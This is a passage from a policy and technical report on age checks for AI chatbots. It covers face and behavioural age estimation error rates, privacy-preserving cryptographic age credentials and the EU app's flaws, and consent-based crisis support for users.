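Regula's program keeps out nearly all minors, but it also fails 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. For them, a face scan is mostly an extra step before showing a document. NIST's overall failure rate for adults aged 18 to 71 is much lower, at about 13%, because most people in that range are well over 25. A chatbot with many users in their early twenties would send a larger share to a second check.

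Raising the age threshold from 25 to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who pass Regula's program from 2.4% to 0.5%. It also raises the share of adults who need another check from about 13% to 19%.

Conditions at home may be worse than in the test. Yoti's average error for people aged 18 to 24 was 3.3 years on office photographs but 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings. NIST also did not test make-up, disguises or repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter because estimates vary even when the face hardly changes. When NIST ran the programs on 1,991 of an artist's daily self-portraits, even the steadiest program's errors varied by about two years.

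A 17-year-old with a 2.4% chance of passing would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts by the same person aren't fully independent, but it is still a good reason to limit retries.

Age estimation software keeps improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers NIST's May 2026 results, in which a new Dermalog program had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate, at 1.7%. Dermalog's earlier programs were in the weaker half of the 2025 results, so an operator should look up the results for the exact version it is buying.

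### Australia's trial

Australia's government funded a separate trial before its under-16 social media ban. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers 13 suppliers of age estimation and about 28,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The trial concluded that age estimation can work in Australia, but its results at a threshold of 16 show how little a bare threshold achieves:

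| True age | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as 16 or over | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

Acceptance rises gradually with age and barely jumps at the legal age. Nearly three in four 15-year-olds passed, while one in seven 16-year-olds failed. These are averages for six suppliers. The testers excluded two others for consistently poor results, so the average for all eight would be worse.

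The trial's advice on buffers is based on the wrong kind of error, because it uses the rate of wrongful rejections to set a threshold meant to prevent wrongful acceptances. Systems correctly accepted at least 95% of users only from about age 19, and the trial's recommendation is therefore to require an estimated age of 19. A higher threshold would keep out more 15-year-olds, but it would also turn away more 16-year-olds, who were already rejected too often. For an age limit of 18, the trial found that few minors get through once the threshold is 21 or 22, which is more useful to a chatbot operator.

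In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the Australian digital rights group EFA objects to the trial's optimism, arguing that "private, efficient and effective" is an aspiration and does not describe all the methods tested. The objection seems fair for face estimation without a buffer, since most 15-year-olds passed a check meant to exclude them. The technology looks much better with a buffer and a decent second check.

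### Errors by sex, origin and skin tone

Most of the programs NIST tested were more likely to overestimate the ages of girls than of boys. Yoti's newest program estimated that 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over. For Regula, the rates were 1.2% and 0.3%.

Errors also vary by region of birth. Yoti's program estimated that about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia were 25 or over, compared with 5% of girls and 0.6% of boys born in Eastern Europe. Even Regula's program made this error for about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa. The numbers for each group are uncertain by a few percentage points, but the gap between girls and boys is too large to dismiss. If an operator relied on these programs, girls would be more likely than boys to lose the protections meant for minors.

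NIST used region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and did not measure skin tone, because estimating it from photographs is unreliable. The Australian trial did measure skin tone, and Persona's own account of its results gives an average error of 1.39 years for people with the lightest skin and 1.95 years, or 40% more, for those with the darkest. Only 206 of the samples came from people with the darkest skin, compared with 989 from those with the lightest.

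The trial's final report found no significant evidence of systemic disparity between skin tone groups, but its volume on age estimation lists more false positives for users with darker skin as a problem to fix. The Guardian analysed the data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds (Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*). That would mean more minors from these groups are classed as old enough and more adults as too young. Together, these findings make the official conclusion look overstated, although the Guardian's finding doesn't strictly contradict it, because background and skin tone are different measures.

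### A million accounts

Chatbot operators have revealed much less about behavioural prediction than NIST has about faces. OpenAI says its system is not perfect but gives no error rates in its announcement or on its help page. The only reported figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which found that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time (Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*). About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder, so a 12% miss rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

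The share of minors that a system misses is hard to judge without knowing the share of adults it wrongly flags, because a system could miss no minors by flagging everyone.

Suppose a chatbot has a million accounts, of which 80,000 belong to minors. Its age-estimation system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 920,000 adults. It therefore flags 72,000 minors and 46,000 adults, and misses 8,000 minors. Adults hold 39% of the 118,000 flagged accounts, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly.

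The proportion of minors matters as much as the quality of the system. If only 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to minors, the same error rates would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so 73% of the flagged users would be adults. An operator whose users are mostly office workers would therefore wrongly flag many adults for each minor it found.

The operator can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. The next table shows the trade-off for the original million accounts, assuming that the system gives each account a score and the scores for minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A real system's numbers would differ.

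| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16,000 | 17,000 | 21% |
| 90% | 8,000 | 46,000 | 39% |
| 95% | 4,000 | 92,000 | 55% |
| 99% | 800 | 252,000 | 76% |

The number of extra adults flagged for each extra minor found rises with each step. It is fewer than four from 80% to 90%, between 11 and 12 from 90% to 95%, and 50 from 95% to 99%.

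An operator could reasonably accept a ratio of 50 adults per minor if the adults lose only flirtatious roleplay until they take a selfie, but the ratio is far too high if they lose the whole service, as they would on a chatbot that excludes minors. A better system would reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

### Who bears the errors

An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can usually fix the mistake in a few minutes if they have a passport and are willing to take a selfie. An adult without documents may also succeed if Persona accepts a selfie alone in their country. But a 19-year-old without documents who looks 17 could fail the selfie check and then have no way out of the teen version.

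Other adults have documents but won't show them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who saw the appeal as an invasion of privacy. Leaks of ID images give them a reason to worry, and someone hiding from a violent partner may have a stronger one. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with minors, even in creative writing, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Under that rule, a 45-year-old woman misclassified as a minor could be refused help with a memoir about her brother's suicide unless she showed ID.

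The system also makes the opposite error of treating some teenagers as adults, and few of them will report it. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* advises parents to ask the teenager to verify their age, because a parent can't do it for them. A teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to refuse. One who agrees may not find the option where that page describes it, because the age setting doesn't show it for accounts already classed as adult, according to OpenAI's other help page. The teenager can still go to the verification page directly.

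Adults who notice they have been mistaken for minors complain to the company and the press, while teenagers who are mistaken for adults generally stay quiet. An operator that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to flag fewer accounts and miss more minors. OpenAI restricts accounts by default when in doubt about age, which has the opposite effect, at least until enough paying customers object.

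### How private is a guess?

The privacy argument for estimation is strong. In the first example, 874,000 of the 920,000 adults never have to show their face or a document, but all of them would have to if the operator verified everyone. OpenAI called asking some adults for ID a "privacy compromise" but considered it worthwhile.

But behavioural prediction analyses all million users, including everyone it never flags. Somebody who talks to a chatbot about drugs or a wish to die may find an analysis of what they discuss and when more intrusive than a photograph. Behavioural prediction also works better the longer the operator can follow an account, which gives the operator a reason to link visits it might otherwise keep separate.

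OpenAI would reply that it already holds the conversations and checks them for signs of danger. The extra intrusion is smaller than it sounds if the only new output is a yes or no about age and the company uses it for nothing else. A small health service that keeps no conversation history can't make that argument, because it would have to start collecting records its users hope it doesn't have.

A face scan needs no record of the user's past behaviour, and the software can delete the picture as soon as it has estimated the user's age. Two suppliers in the Australian trial ran the estimate on the user's own device, so the picture never had to leave it. Persona runs its estimate in the cloud and may keep a ChatGPT user's selfie for up to seven days, much longer than a simple estimate needs. A face scan may therefore be the more private method for a one-time check if the operator chooses a supplier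 that deletes the picture immediately or keeps it on the device. Age credentials and signals from the phone may make both the face scan and the behavioural analysis unnecessary.

Age estimation also reduces privacy most for the people it misjudges. An adult who works nights, asks for help with school subjects and opened an account last week is more likely to have to hand over a selfie. I think that is still better than requiring one from everybody, as long as people who refuse can keep using a version that helps them in a crisis.

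### How an operator would notice failure

A high rate of successful appeals shows that the system flags many adults, but the rate can also be low when many are flagged, because some don't appeal. Suppose that 20,000 of the 46,000 wrongly flagged adults appeal and win. The operator has then reversed 17% of its 118,000 decisions and might conclude that the other 83% were right, when only 61% of the people it flagged were minors. The other 26,000 adults didn't mind the teen version, didn't see the email, had no documents, or left.

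The operator can find some of these people by looking at abandoned checks. Users who take the selfie but stop when Persona asks for an ID may lack documents or distrust the firm, though some will be minors who realise they are about to fail. The operator could separate these groups a little by asking people why they stopped and tracking how many never return.

Neither number covers minors whom the system never flagged. To estimate how many it misses, the operator needs volunteers who let it run the prediction on their accounts and whose ages it has confirmed another way. With 1,000 minors, it could measure a 10% miss rate to within about two percentage points, although families who volunteer may not be typical. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) called for outside auditors to test OpenAI's system. The auditors should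 publish both error rates at the threshold the company uses, because a company can make either rate look good if it is reported alone.

Researchers have paid little attention to these mistakes. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children. Only 25 dealt with accuracy, error or fairness, compared with 52 on rights and access. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a system wrongly excluded a child, or what the child could do about it.

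Shared accounts cause errors that accuracy tests on individuals won't reveal. A father may ask about his mortgage on the same account his daughter uses for homework and to talk about hurting herself. The age prediction can be right about only one of them, and may switch back and forth. If OpenAI flags the account and the father verifies his age, OpenAI stops predicting, and his daughter gets the adult version whenever she uses his login. OpenAI could resume the analysis on verified accounts to catch such cases, but it would then be going back on its offer to every adult who submitted a selfie to stop the analysis.

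## Proving age without revealing identity

A person can prove to a chatbot operator that they are over 18 without showing their face, name or birth date. Cryptographers worked out how to do this in the early 2000s, but it is still rare. In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, considers the cryptography fairly straightforward but the legal, economic and social obstacles possibly insurmountable.

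### From the issuer to the chatbot

An age credential involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. The issuer is an organisation that already knows the user's age, such as a government agency or a bank, and it signs the credential. The holder is the user, who stores it on their phone. The verifier is the chatbot operator, which checks it.

Suppose the 40-year-old woman in Lyon wants to unlock an adult feature of a chatbot. In the simplest version, this happens:

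1. Her phone creates a private key, which stays in a secure chip, and a matching public key.
2. She identifies herself to the issuer once, for example by scanning her ID card or logging in to her bank.
3. The issuer writes a statement that the holder of this public key is over 18 and signs it. Anyone can check the signature, but only the issuer can produce it.
4. Days or weeks later, she asks for the adult feature. The operator sends her phone a request for proof and a fresh random number.
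5. She approves the request. Her phone signs the random number with its private key and sends this signature along with the credential. An eavesdropper can't reuse the answer, because the next request will contain a different number.
6. The operator's software checks both signatures, the expiry date and whether the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. Then it unlocks the feature.

Uploading a photo of her ID card would have given the operator her name, address and document number, as *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) points out. The photo would also have been weaker evidence because, as the technical blog Educated Guesswork explains, the security features on a physical card are designed for someone holding it.

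The issuer takes no part in steps 4 to 6, so it doesn't have to know that she uses a chatbot. But when Persona checks a ChatGPT user's age, it knows which service requested the check. For this reason, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) advises against live checks by an outside company.

How private the credential is depends on what the phone sends in step 5. Lueks and colleagues list three properties a good system needs. With selective disclosure, the phone reveals only the fact the operator needs. With verifier unlinkability, operators can't tell that two proofs came from the same holder. With issuer unlinkability, the issuer can't tell where somebody has used a credential. The EU's digital identity rules require all three, but the simplest technology provides only the first.

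### Salted hashes and single-use tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of data but can't feasibly turn back into that data. The issuer hashes each fact about the user separately, such as her name, her birth date and "over 18", and signs the list of hashes. When she needs to prove her age, her phone sends the signed list and the single fact "over 18". The operator hashes that fact, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. It sees her name and birth date only as hashes.

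The operator could work out a birth date from a plain hash by hashing all 36,525 dates in the past hundred years and seeing which one matched. The issuer therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to each fact before hashing it. The phone reveals a fact's salt only when it discloses that fact.

The weakness of a standard credential is that its signed list looks the same on every visit and so works like a serial number. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which compares several credential systems, notes that the credential is recognisable even when the holder discloses no facts.

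Suppose the woman has no account, clears her cookies and shows a token on each visit. The codes in the table stand for the token's signature.

| Visit | One reused token | Single-use tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, from home, about an HIV test | 7F3A | 7F3A |
| Thursday, from work, about leaving her husband | 7F3A | C19D |
| Saturday, on a dating site that knows her name | 7F3A | 52E8 |

The reused token lets the chatbot operator tell that the same person visited on Monday and Thursday. If the operator obtains the dating site's records, it also learns her name. Single-use tokens leave no matching entries in the records.

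The issuer can sign single-use tokens in batches of, say, 30. Each token needs its own salts and its own phone key, and the issuer has to round the time of issue, since 30 tokens stamped with the same second would be easy to group. If the batch runs out while the phone is offline, the app must either fail to prove the user's age or reuse a token, which would let two visits be linked.

Batches don't protect her from the issuer, which could keep a list showing that 7F3A, C19D and 52E8 all belong to her. If the operator and the issuer compared records, they could identify her and connect all three visits. A law can forbid the issuer to keep that list, but she can't check whether the issuer complies.

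### Signatures that the phone can disguise

Some signature schemes let the phone change a signature so that it still passes the test but no longer looks like the one the issuer produced. The cryptographers David Pointcheval and Olivier Sanders published a simple one in 2016. The issuer has two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and encodes the statement "over 18" as a number *m*. It picks a random element *h* of a mathematical group in which raising to a power is easy and undoing it is infeasible. The signature is the pair

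(*h*, *h*<sup>*x* + *ym*</sup>).

Before each visit, the phone picks a new random number *r* and raises both halves to that power:

(*h*<sup>*r*</sup>, *h*<sup>*r*(*x* + *ym*)</sup>).

The second half is still the first half raised to the power *x* + *ym*, and the operator checks this using the issuer's public key. But both halves are new, and any "over 18" signature could have produced this pair with a suitable *r*, so even the issuer can't tell which one the phone started from.

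A real credential must also be tied to one phone, so it contains a secret unique to that phone. The phone masks this secret with another random number and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret. Bellovin bases his proposal on a scheme with similar properties that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001.

These schemes have all three privacy properties, and a person can use one credential for years without its uses being linked. Their main drawback is that the secure chips in today's phones and the systems governments use to sign documents mostly support older kinds of signature that can't be disguised this way.

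### Zero-knowledge proofs over existing documents

Another approach uses the existing signatures on identity documents but keeps them hidden. A passport chip contains the holder's details and a government's signature on them, and a digital driving licence works in a similar way. The phone can prove that it holds such a document without sending it.

To prove a user's age without revealing their identity, software turns the operator's checks into a long list of equations. These can all be satisfied only if the signature is valid, the document shows that the holder is old enough, and the right phone has signed the operator's random number. The phone then proves that it has values that satisfy every equation, without revealing them to the operator. The operator tests the proof with random challenges, which a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

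In 2024, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google published a proof design for ECDSA, a type of signature that many digital identity documents already use. Their proof took about 1.2 seconds on a phone, and *Clear Human Web* now gives a time of under a second for such proofs. Google released its code in 2025 and named the dating app Bumble as an early partner. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues were still cautious because the system is very complex, relies on very recent cryptography and had not yet had enough outside review.

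Information copied from a passport chip doesn't show who is holding the passport. A teenager could scan a parent's passport unless the app compares the passport photograph with a live face, which it can do on the phone.

The next table compares the methods. In each case the operator normally also learns which issuer signed the credential.

| Method | What the issuer learns | What the operator learns | Could they identify the user together? |
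|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes, reused | Who she is when it signs | "Over 18", and that she has been before | Yes |
| Salted hashes, single-use | Who she is, and how often she needs more tokens | "Over 18" | Yes, if the issuer keeps a list |
| Disguised signatures | Who she is when it signs | "Over 18" | Not from the credential |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a document | Nothing new | "Over 18" | Not from the proof |

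The last column covers only the credential, and the two companies may have other records to compare. If the phone fetches a token at 21:04 and uses it at 21:05 from the same IP address, the companies can identify her by comparing their logs, however strong the cryptography is. Bellovin recommends fetching credentials in advance and hiding the IP address with Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers. A logged-in user gains less, because the account already links her visits.

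### The EU app and the delayed wallet

The European Commission has built a free age verification app that countries can adapt. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced on 15 April 2026 that it was technically ready, and researchers found vulnerabilities within hours, according to King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). Paul Moore, a security consultant, found that the app left sensitive data unprotected on the phone. Baptiste Robert, a French hacker who tests systems for flaws, confirmed many of the problems and said someone could bypass the PIN and fingerprint checks, according to reporting reposted on longform.social.

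These were faults in one app that programmers can fix, but Moore's later attacks are harder to deal with. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* describes two browser extensions he built within minutes using Claude. One imitated the app but left out the ID check. The other, from July, captured a website's request and forwarded it to an automated phone elsewhere, which sent back a genuine proof. Both attacks let a person of any age pass as an adult, though neither revealed anyone's identity.

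The European Commission's August revision of the *EU Age Verification Blueprint* makes zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method, with an ordinary salted-hash credential as a fallback. Issuers must also check that the app is genuine. This check should stop the imitation app if it works as intended, though Moore had predicted that both extensions would survive further protections. It does not appear to stop the forwarded request, because the phone that answers is genuine.

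The software doesn't yet match the specification. *Clear Human Web*, published in November, reports that zero-knowledge proofs are optional in the Commission's reference library and switched off in its reference app. A national app that copied those settings would depend on batches, and its users would have to trust the issuer not to keep a list.

France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the EU's proof-of-age system. The European Commission wants every member state to offer at least one compatible app by 31 December 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. No major chatbot appears to accept the EU proof yet. An operator that wanted to accept it would have to build and host its own checking software, because the Commission provides its version only for development and testing.

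The EU digital identity wallet is a broader app for documents such as ID cards, driving licences and education records. Member states were supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Latvian official Gatis Ozols said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the Commission was still working on the certification requirements (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). But Romania has launched a wallet (Liang, *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026). Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that wallets could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026).

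The delay matters for chatbots because the proposed EU KIDS Act would rely on wallets for age checks in the long term. If its duties began before most people had a wallet, operators would use selfies and ID photos instead.

### France's double anonymity

France already requires pornography sites to offer at least one age check with "double anonymity". The site must not learn who the visitor is, and the company that confirms the visitor's age must not learn which site they are visiting. In 2022, the French privacy regulator and the cryptographer Olivier Blazy demonstrated a way to do this. Their demonstration used group signatures, which show that an approved issuer signed the proof without revealing which one. The issuer might be the visitor's bank or phone company, and knowing which one would make the visitor easier to identify.

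Sites and their suppliers may not all follow the rule, and outsiders have done little testing. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes security tests of the age checks on European adult websites and identifies few earlier studies that had tried to break such systems.

General chatbots don't have to follow the French rule, but it is a good model for chatbots that handle sensitive matters, and it is easier to explain to users than a zero-knowledge proof. According to Inside Privacy, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for children under 15 because of the effect its age checks would have had on privacy.

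### Signals from phones and app stores

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, under which phones will send apps an age bracket from 2027, uses no cryptographic proof. As Eichen and Leong explain, a chatbot app must request this age bracket when someone downloads and launches it, so chatbots covered by Adam's Law will have to accept this kind of age check. Apple already has a similar feature, Declared Age Range, which lets apps ask for a user's age range.

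Lueks and colleagues rate device signals highly for privacy and convenience. The phone usually holds the user's personal data already, so the check creates few new risks, and the operator only has to read a message. But the operator can't tell whether the message is true.

An age bracket also reveals more than "over 18" does. If an app reads the signal daily and a user moves from the 16-to-17 bracket to the adult one on 4 May, the operator learns her exact date of birth. The operator could avoid this by reading the signal only when needed and storing just "minor" or "adult".

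If a browser doesn't pass on an age signal, an operator could use a cryptographic proof of age instead. The draft rules in California and Colorado don't rule this out, and neither does New York's law.

### People without documents or phones

A user must identify herself to somebody before she can prove her age anonymously. In July 2026, someone on a cryptography mailing list asked whether anonymous age verification is possible. Bellovin (2026) replied in *Anonymous age verification* that it is, provided the user can give an issuer suitable evidence. He considers providing this evidence the biggest obstacle, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, which have no national ID card.

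His 2025 paper describes "Chris", a pensioner in rural America who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child. To get photo ID, Chris may have to order an old birth certificate from another state, find utility bills in the right name and persuade the child to drive 80 kilometres to the office that issues it. Chris then faces the embarrassing question of what the ID is for. Chris may also rely on the family's computer or one at the public library, and neither is a good place to keep a private key.

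EFF's *Age Assurance Methods Explained* (2025) also lists undocumented immigrants and homeless people among those shut out by age checks. Many of them have good reasons to want a free, anonymous source of advice.

Supporters can reply that people need fewer documents if more organisations can issue credentials. Lueks and colleagues suggest banks and health insurers, which already know many customers' ages. The problem largely disappears in countries like Estonia, where citizens must have a digital ID card. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that no single source of age information is enough, and that a practical system must accept several and let users choose a more private one where available.

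Neither reply helps someone who has no bank account, insurance or current ID. The best protection for them is a chatbot that gives useful, careful answers without proof of age and asks for a credential only when someone wants an adult feature.

Someone also has to pay the issuers. Bellovin expects websites to pay, and they would then prefer cheap issuers that serve fewer places or check documents carelessly. Billing can also harm privacy, because an issuer that charges each operator per proof has to count the proofs. Public funding avoids much of this problem, and the EU is giving its software away.

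### Borrowed phones and forwarded proofs

Blazy describes the simplest way to cheat. He proves his age in the app, and then his nephew unlocks his phone and uses it to pass as an adult. No cryptography can detect that a different person is holding the phone. Lueks and colleagues compare this kind of sharing to an adult buying alcohol for a child. A stored credential makes it easier because one adult's help can give a child access for months, while a live check would need the adult to be there every time.

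In Moore's forwarding attack, one adult's phone could answer age checks for thousands of strangers, possibly for money. An operator could easily stop this if it could see the same credential arriving 10,000 times in an hour, but unlinkability is designed to hide that repetition, so strong privacy for honest users also protects the person renting out proofs.

One partial remedy is to issue tokens in batches, which lets the issuer notice a phone that uses hundreds a day. Another is a credential that produces a code that stays the same for one site during one period but can't be matched across sites or periods. The operator could then limit use or enforce a short ban without learning a name. *Clear Human Web* lists newly announced browser systems that work this way, but they don't attest to age, and the zero-knowledge proofs it reviewed don't offer such codes.

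Bellovin's scheme discourages users from sharing credentials because anyone who receives one of a user's secret keys can work out the user's main key. That deters people only if the main key also unlocks things they care about, such as a bank account. Losing a credential used only to prove age does less harm, so people are more tempted to lend it.

A Commission spokesperson told TechRadar that the app also relies on parents and is meant to stop children from coming across inappropriate content unintentionally. That is a much more modest aim than keeping determined teenagers out, and the app can probably achieve it. This may be enough for a chatbot that requires the age check only for erotic roleplay, but not for an operator that makes the adult version dangerous and relies on the credential to keep out every 15-year-old.

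### Dependence on Google and Apple

Every defence against copying credentials further restricts what people can do with their own phones. The private key must stay in a secure chip, and the issuer must be able to tell a genuine app from an imitation. Plans for the EU app mentioned Google Play Integrity and Apple App Attestation, which the two companies use to vouch for a device and its software. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a contributor urged the Commission to drop the idea because of the dependence it would create.

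Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that credentials must now be tied to hardware, which worries people who use Linux or alternative versions of Android. Those who chose these systems to avoid surveillance may be especially reluctant to provide a selfie instead. Babenhauserheide's *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea* (2026) compares the arrangement to copy protection on films and argues that it provides security against users instead of for them.

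The comparison is apt, but the problem is hard to avoid entirely. If owners can copy their credentials freely, a single adult can publish one for everybody to use. The Commission could reduce the dependence by accepting secure hardware from any maker that passes an independent test, including smart cards that need no approved phone. Operators can help by always accepting at least one alternative to the EU app.

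### Lost phones and revocation

If a thief unlocks a stolen phone, its credentials should stop working. The operator could check each credential's serial number against a public list of cancelled ones, but seeing the number would make the user recognisable again. The phone can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the number isn't on the list without revealing it, though this adds further complexity.

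According to Babenhauserheide's reading of the July specification, the EU postponed revocation and made people renew their credentials every three months instead. A thief could therefore pass as an adult for up to three months. Babenhauserheide also objects that frequent renewal gives issuers regular chances to update what they know about a device.

Age credentials need revocation less than most others do, because an adult never becomes a minor again. If a phone is lost, the harm is limited to a thief or child using adult features for a while, and short expiry dates deal with that tolerably well. Bellovin points out that the power to revoke is dangerous if the same credential also gives access to bank accounts and social media, since an authoritarian government could shut a critic out of all of them at once. That is a good reason to keep the age credential separate, even though people are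 then more tempted to lend it.

### Whether checks will spread

The strongest objection to private age checks is that they may lead to many more checks. Moore expects the app to fail at keeping children out and fears that lawmakers will then require people to prove their identity, not just their age. Checks could also spread if the app works. A website might not bother with age checks if it had to collect passport photos, but it could easily demand a free proof that takes a second, even from people asking about a rash.

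In early 2026, more than 400 academics signed a joint statement raising concerns about privacy, security and centralisation in age assurance. AVPA (2026), the trade association for companies that sell age checks, replied that the signatories had judged the whole field by its worst designs, which gather identity data in one place. Its members have a commercial interest, but the point is partly fair, because a zero-knowledge proof avoids many of the risks of a passport database.

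Other computer scientists have objections that better cryptography doesn't answer. Informatics Europe's *IE calls for caution on mandatory age assurance for online services* warns that people can easily get around the checks, that no global system exists for deciding which issuers to trust, and that mandatory checks may discourage people from using privacy tools. The organisation's board wants lawmakers to concentrate on what makes services harmful. *ZKP's Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* argues that most age verification laws fail to keep children out.

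There is already some evidence that age checks spread to new uses. The Commission presented its app in April 2026 mainly for pornography, gambling and possibly social media. Five months later, it proposed extending age checks to chatbots. Babenhauserheide also found a plan to use the system for age-based discounts, including for children. So far the EU has expanded the range of services that may ask for a person's age but not the kinds of information they may ask for, and its system still handles only age.

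Lawmakers could limit the spread of age checks by listing the features that justify one, as the European Data Protection Supervisor has asked them to, and forbidding operators to demand one for anything else. They could also require operators to accept an anonymous proof of age wherever they accept an ID, since operators might not offer that option otherwise.

### An age and no way to reach anyone

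Even a flawless age credential is no more help than Persona's check in locating a user during an emergency. If the woman in Lyon unlocks an adult feature, writes an hour later that she has taken an overdose and then stops typing, the operator knows that an adult is in danger but not where she is.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme has an optional extension that could identify her. Each proof would carry an encrypted identifier, which a designated agent could decrypt and match with the issuer's records. But the agent and the issuer would have to respond within minutes at any hour, and her identity may not reveal where she is tonight. Every other user would also have to accept that somebody could trace their conversations. An operator that wants to be able to reach people has to ask them for an email address or phone number, separately from any proof of age, and they have to be willing to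 give it.

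## Helping a person in crisis with their consent

When someone in crisis accepts help, an operator can do five main things: improve the chatbot's reply, show a local helpline, connect the user to a human counsellor, check on them later, or alert someone they have chosen. Only the last two require a way to reach somebody after the conversation ends.

### Help without contact details

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners chatbot replies to invented messages from young people in trouble. Some thought a flat refusal could do harm, because a teenager who already feels alone may conclude that asking for help is pointless. They also disliked advice that assumed the young person had a parent they could trust. If a child is going hungry because a parent is addicted, telling that parent may make things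 worse. Most wanted the chatbot to ask about the situation before giving advice, which it can do without making the user create an account.

Some of the practitioners wanted the chatbot to name a nearby hospital or support group, but one was bothered by the phrase "let me know where you live". Another suggested that instead of asking for a user's age, the chatbot could explain what is available at different ages and let the user work out which applies. An operator could do the same with location by listing services for several areas.

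The wording of a referral matters too. One practitioner doubted that a 14-year-old with a 33-year-old "partner" would call a national sexual assault line, because the name implies violence and the child may not see the relationship as violent.

Anthropic's Claude shows a banner with crisis services when a separate system detects that a conversation may concern suicide or self-harm. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the services depend on the user's location and that callers needn't give a name. Anthropic also links to a safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, in which users write down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. The plan takes about five minutes and needs no account, and Koko learns nothing about the user's conversations with Claude.

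Many people don't act on a referral. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, includes a study of 654 callers whom the main US helpline network had referred to health care. About two weeks after calling, only 41.9% had followed through. The share was 59.6% among insured callers and 35.6% among uninsured ones, so cost probably deterred some of the others. Helplines are free, but the user still has to find the energy to contact a stranger.

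Google and Anthropic have tried to make it easier for users to contact a crisis line. Gemini users can call, text or chat with one through a "one-touch" panel, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude users can call or text 988 directly from the platform.

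Anthropic doesn't pass Claude conversations to helplines, so the user then has to tell the story again. An operator could instead ask whether the user wants a counsellor to join the chat and, separately, whether the counsellor may read the user's earlier messages. The operator would need the user's country or region but not their name. Chatting in the browser would also avoid giving the helpline the user's phone number, which a call or text may reveal.

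There may not be enough counsellors for this. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning accepted a transfer, helplines worldwide would get about 50,000 extra conversations a month. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022), written shortly before the US network adopted the number 988, says the network answered about 23,000 chats a month. Google has promised helplines $30 million over three years, which is welcome but small compared with that demand.

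### How helplines treat anonymous callers

Helplines have dealt with anonymous people in danger for decades. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review, describes telephone helplines as mostly anonymous. All nine telephone helpline studies it found, including one of the UK charity Samaritans, reported less suicidal distress after the call. These results may exaggerate the benefit, because people often call at their worst moment and might have felt better later anyway. But counsellors evidently don't need a caller's name to have a useful conversation.

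Samaritans promises callers confidentiality and doesn't require a name. Its volunteers have traditionally let callers decide even whether to call an ambulance, with exceptions such as when a child is at risk or the caller can no longer make their own decisions. The best argument for this approach is that some people call only because they trust that nobody will act against their wishes. But it can leave a volunteer on the line with someone who is dying and refuses help.

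The US network makes a wider exception. In its sample consent form, the crisis centre promises strict confidentiality unless the caller's life or someone else's is in danger, in which case it may share information with people who can keep them safe. The guidance also recommends that centres require a court-ordered subpoena before giving the police information about a particular person.

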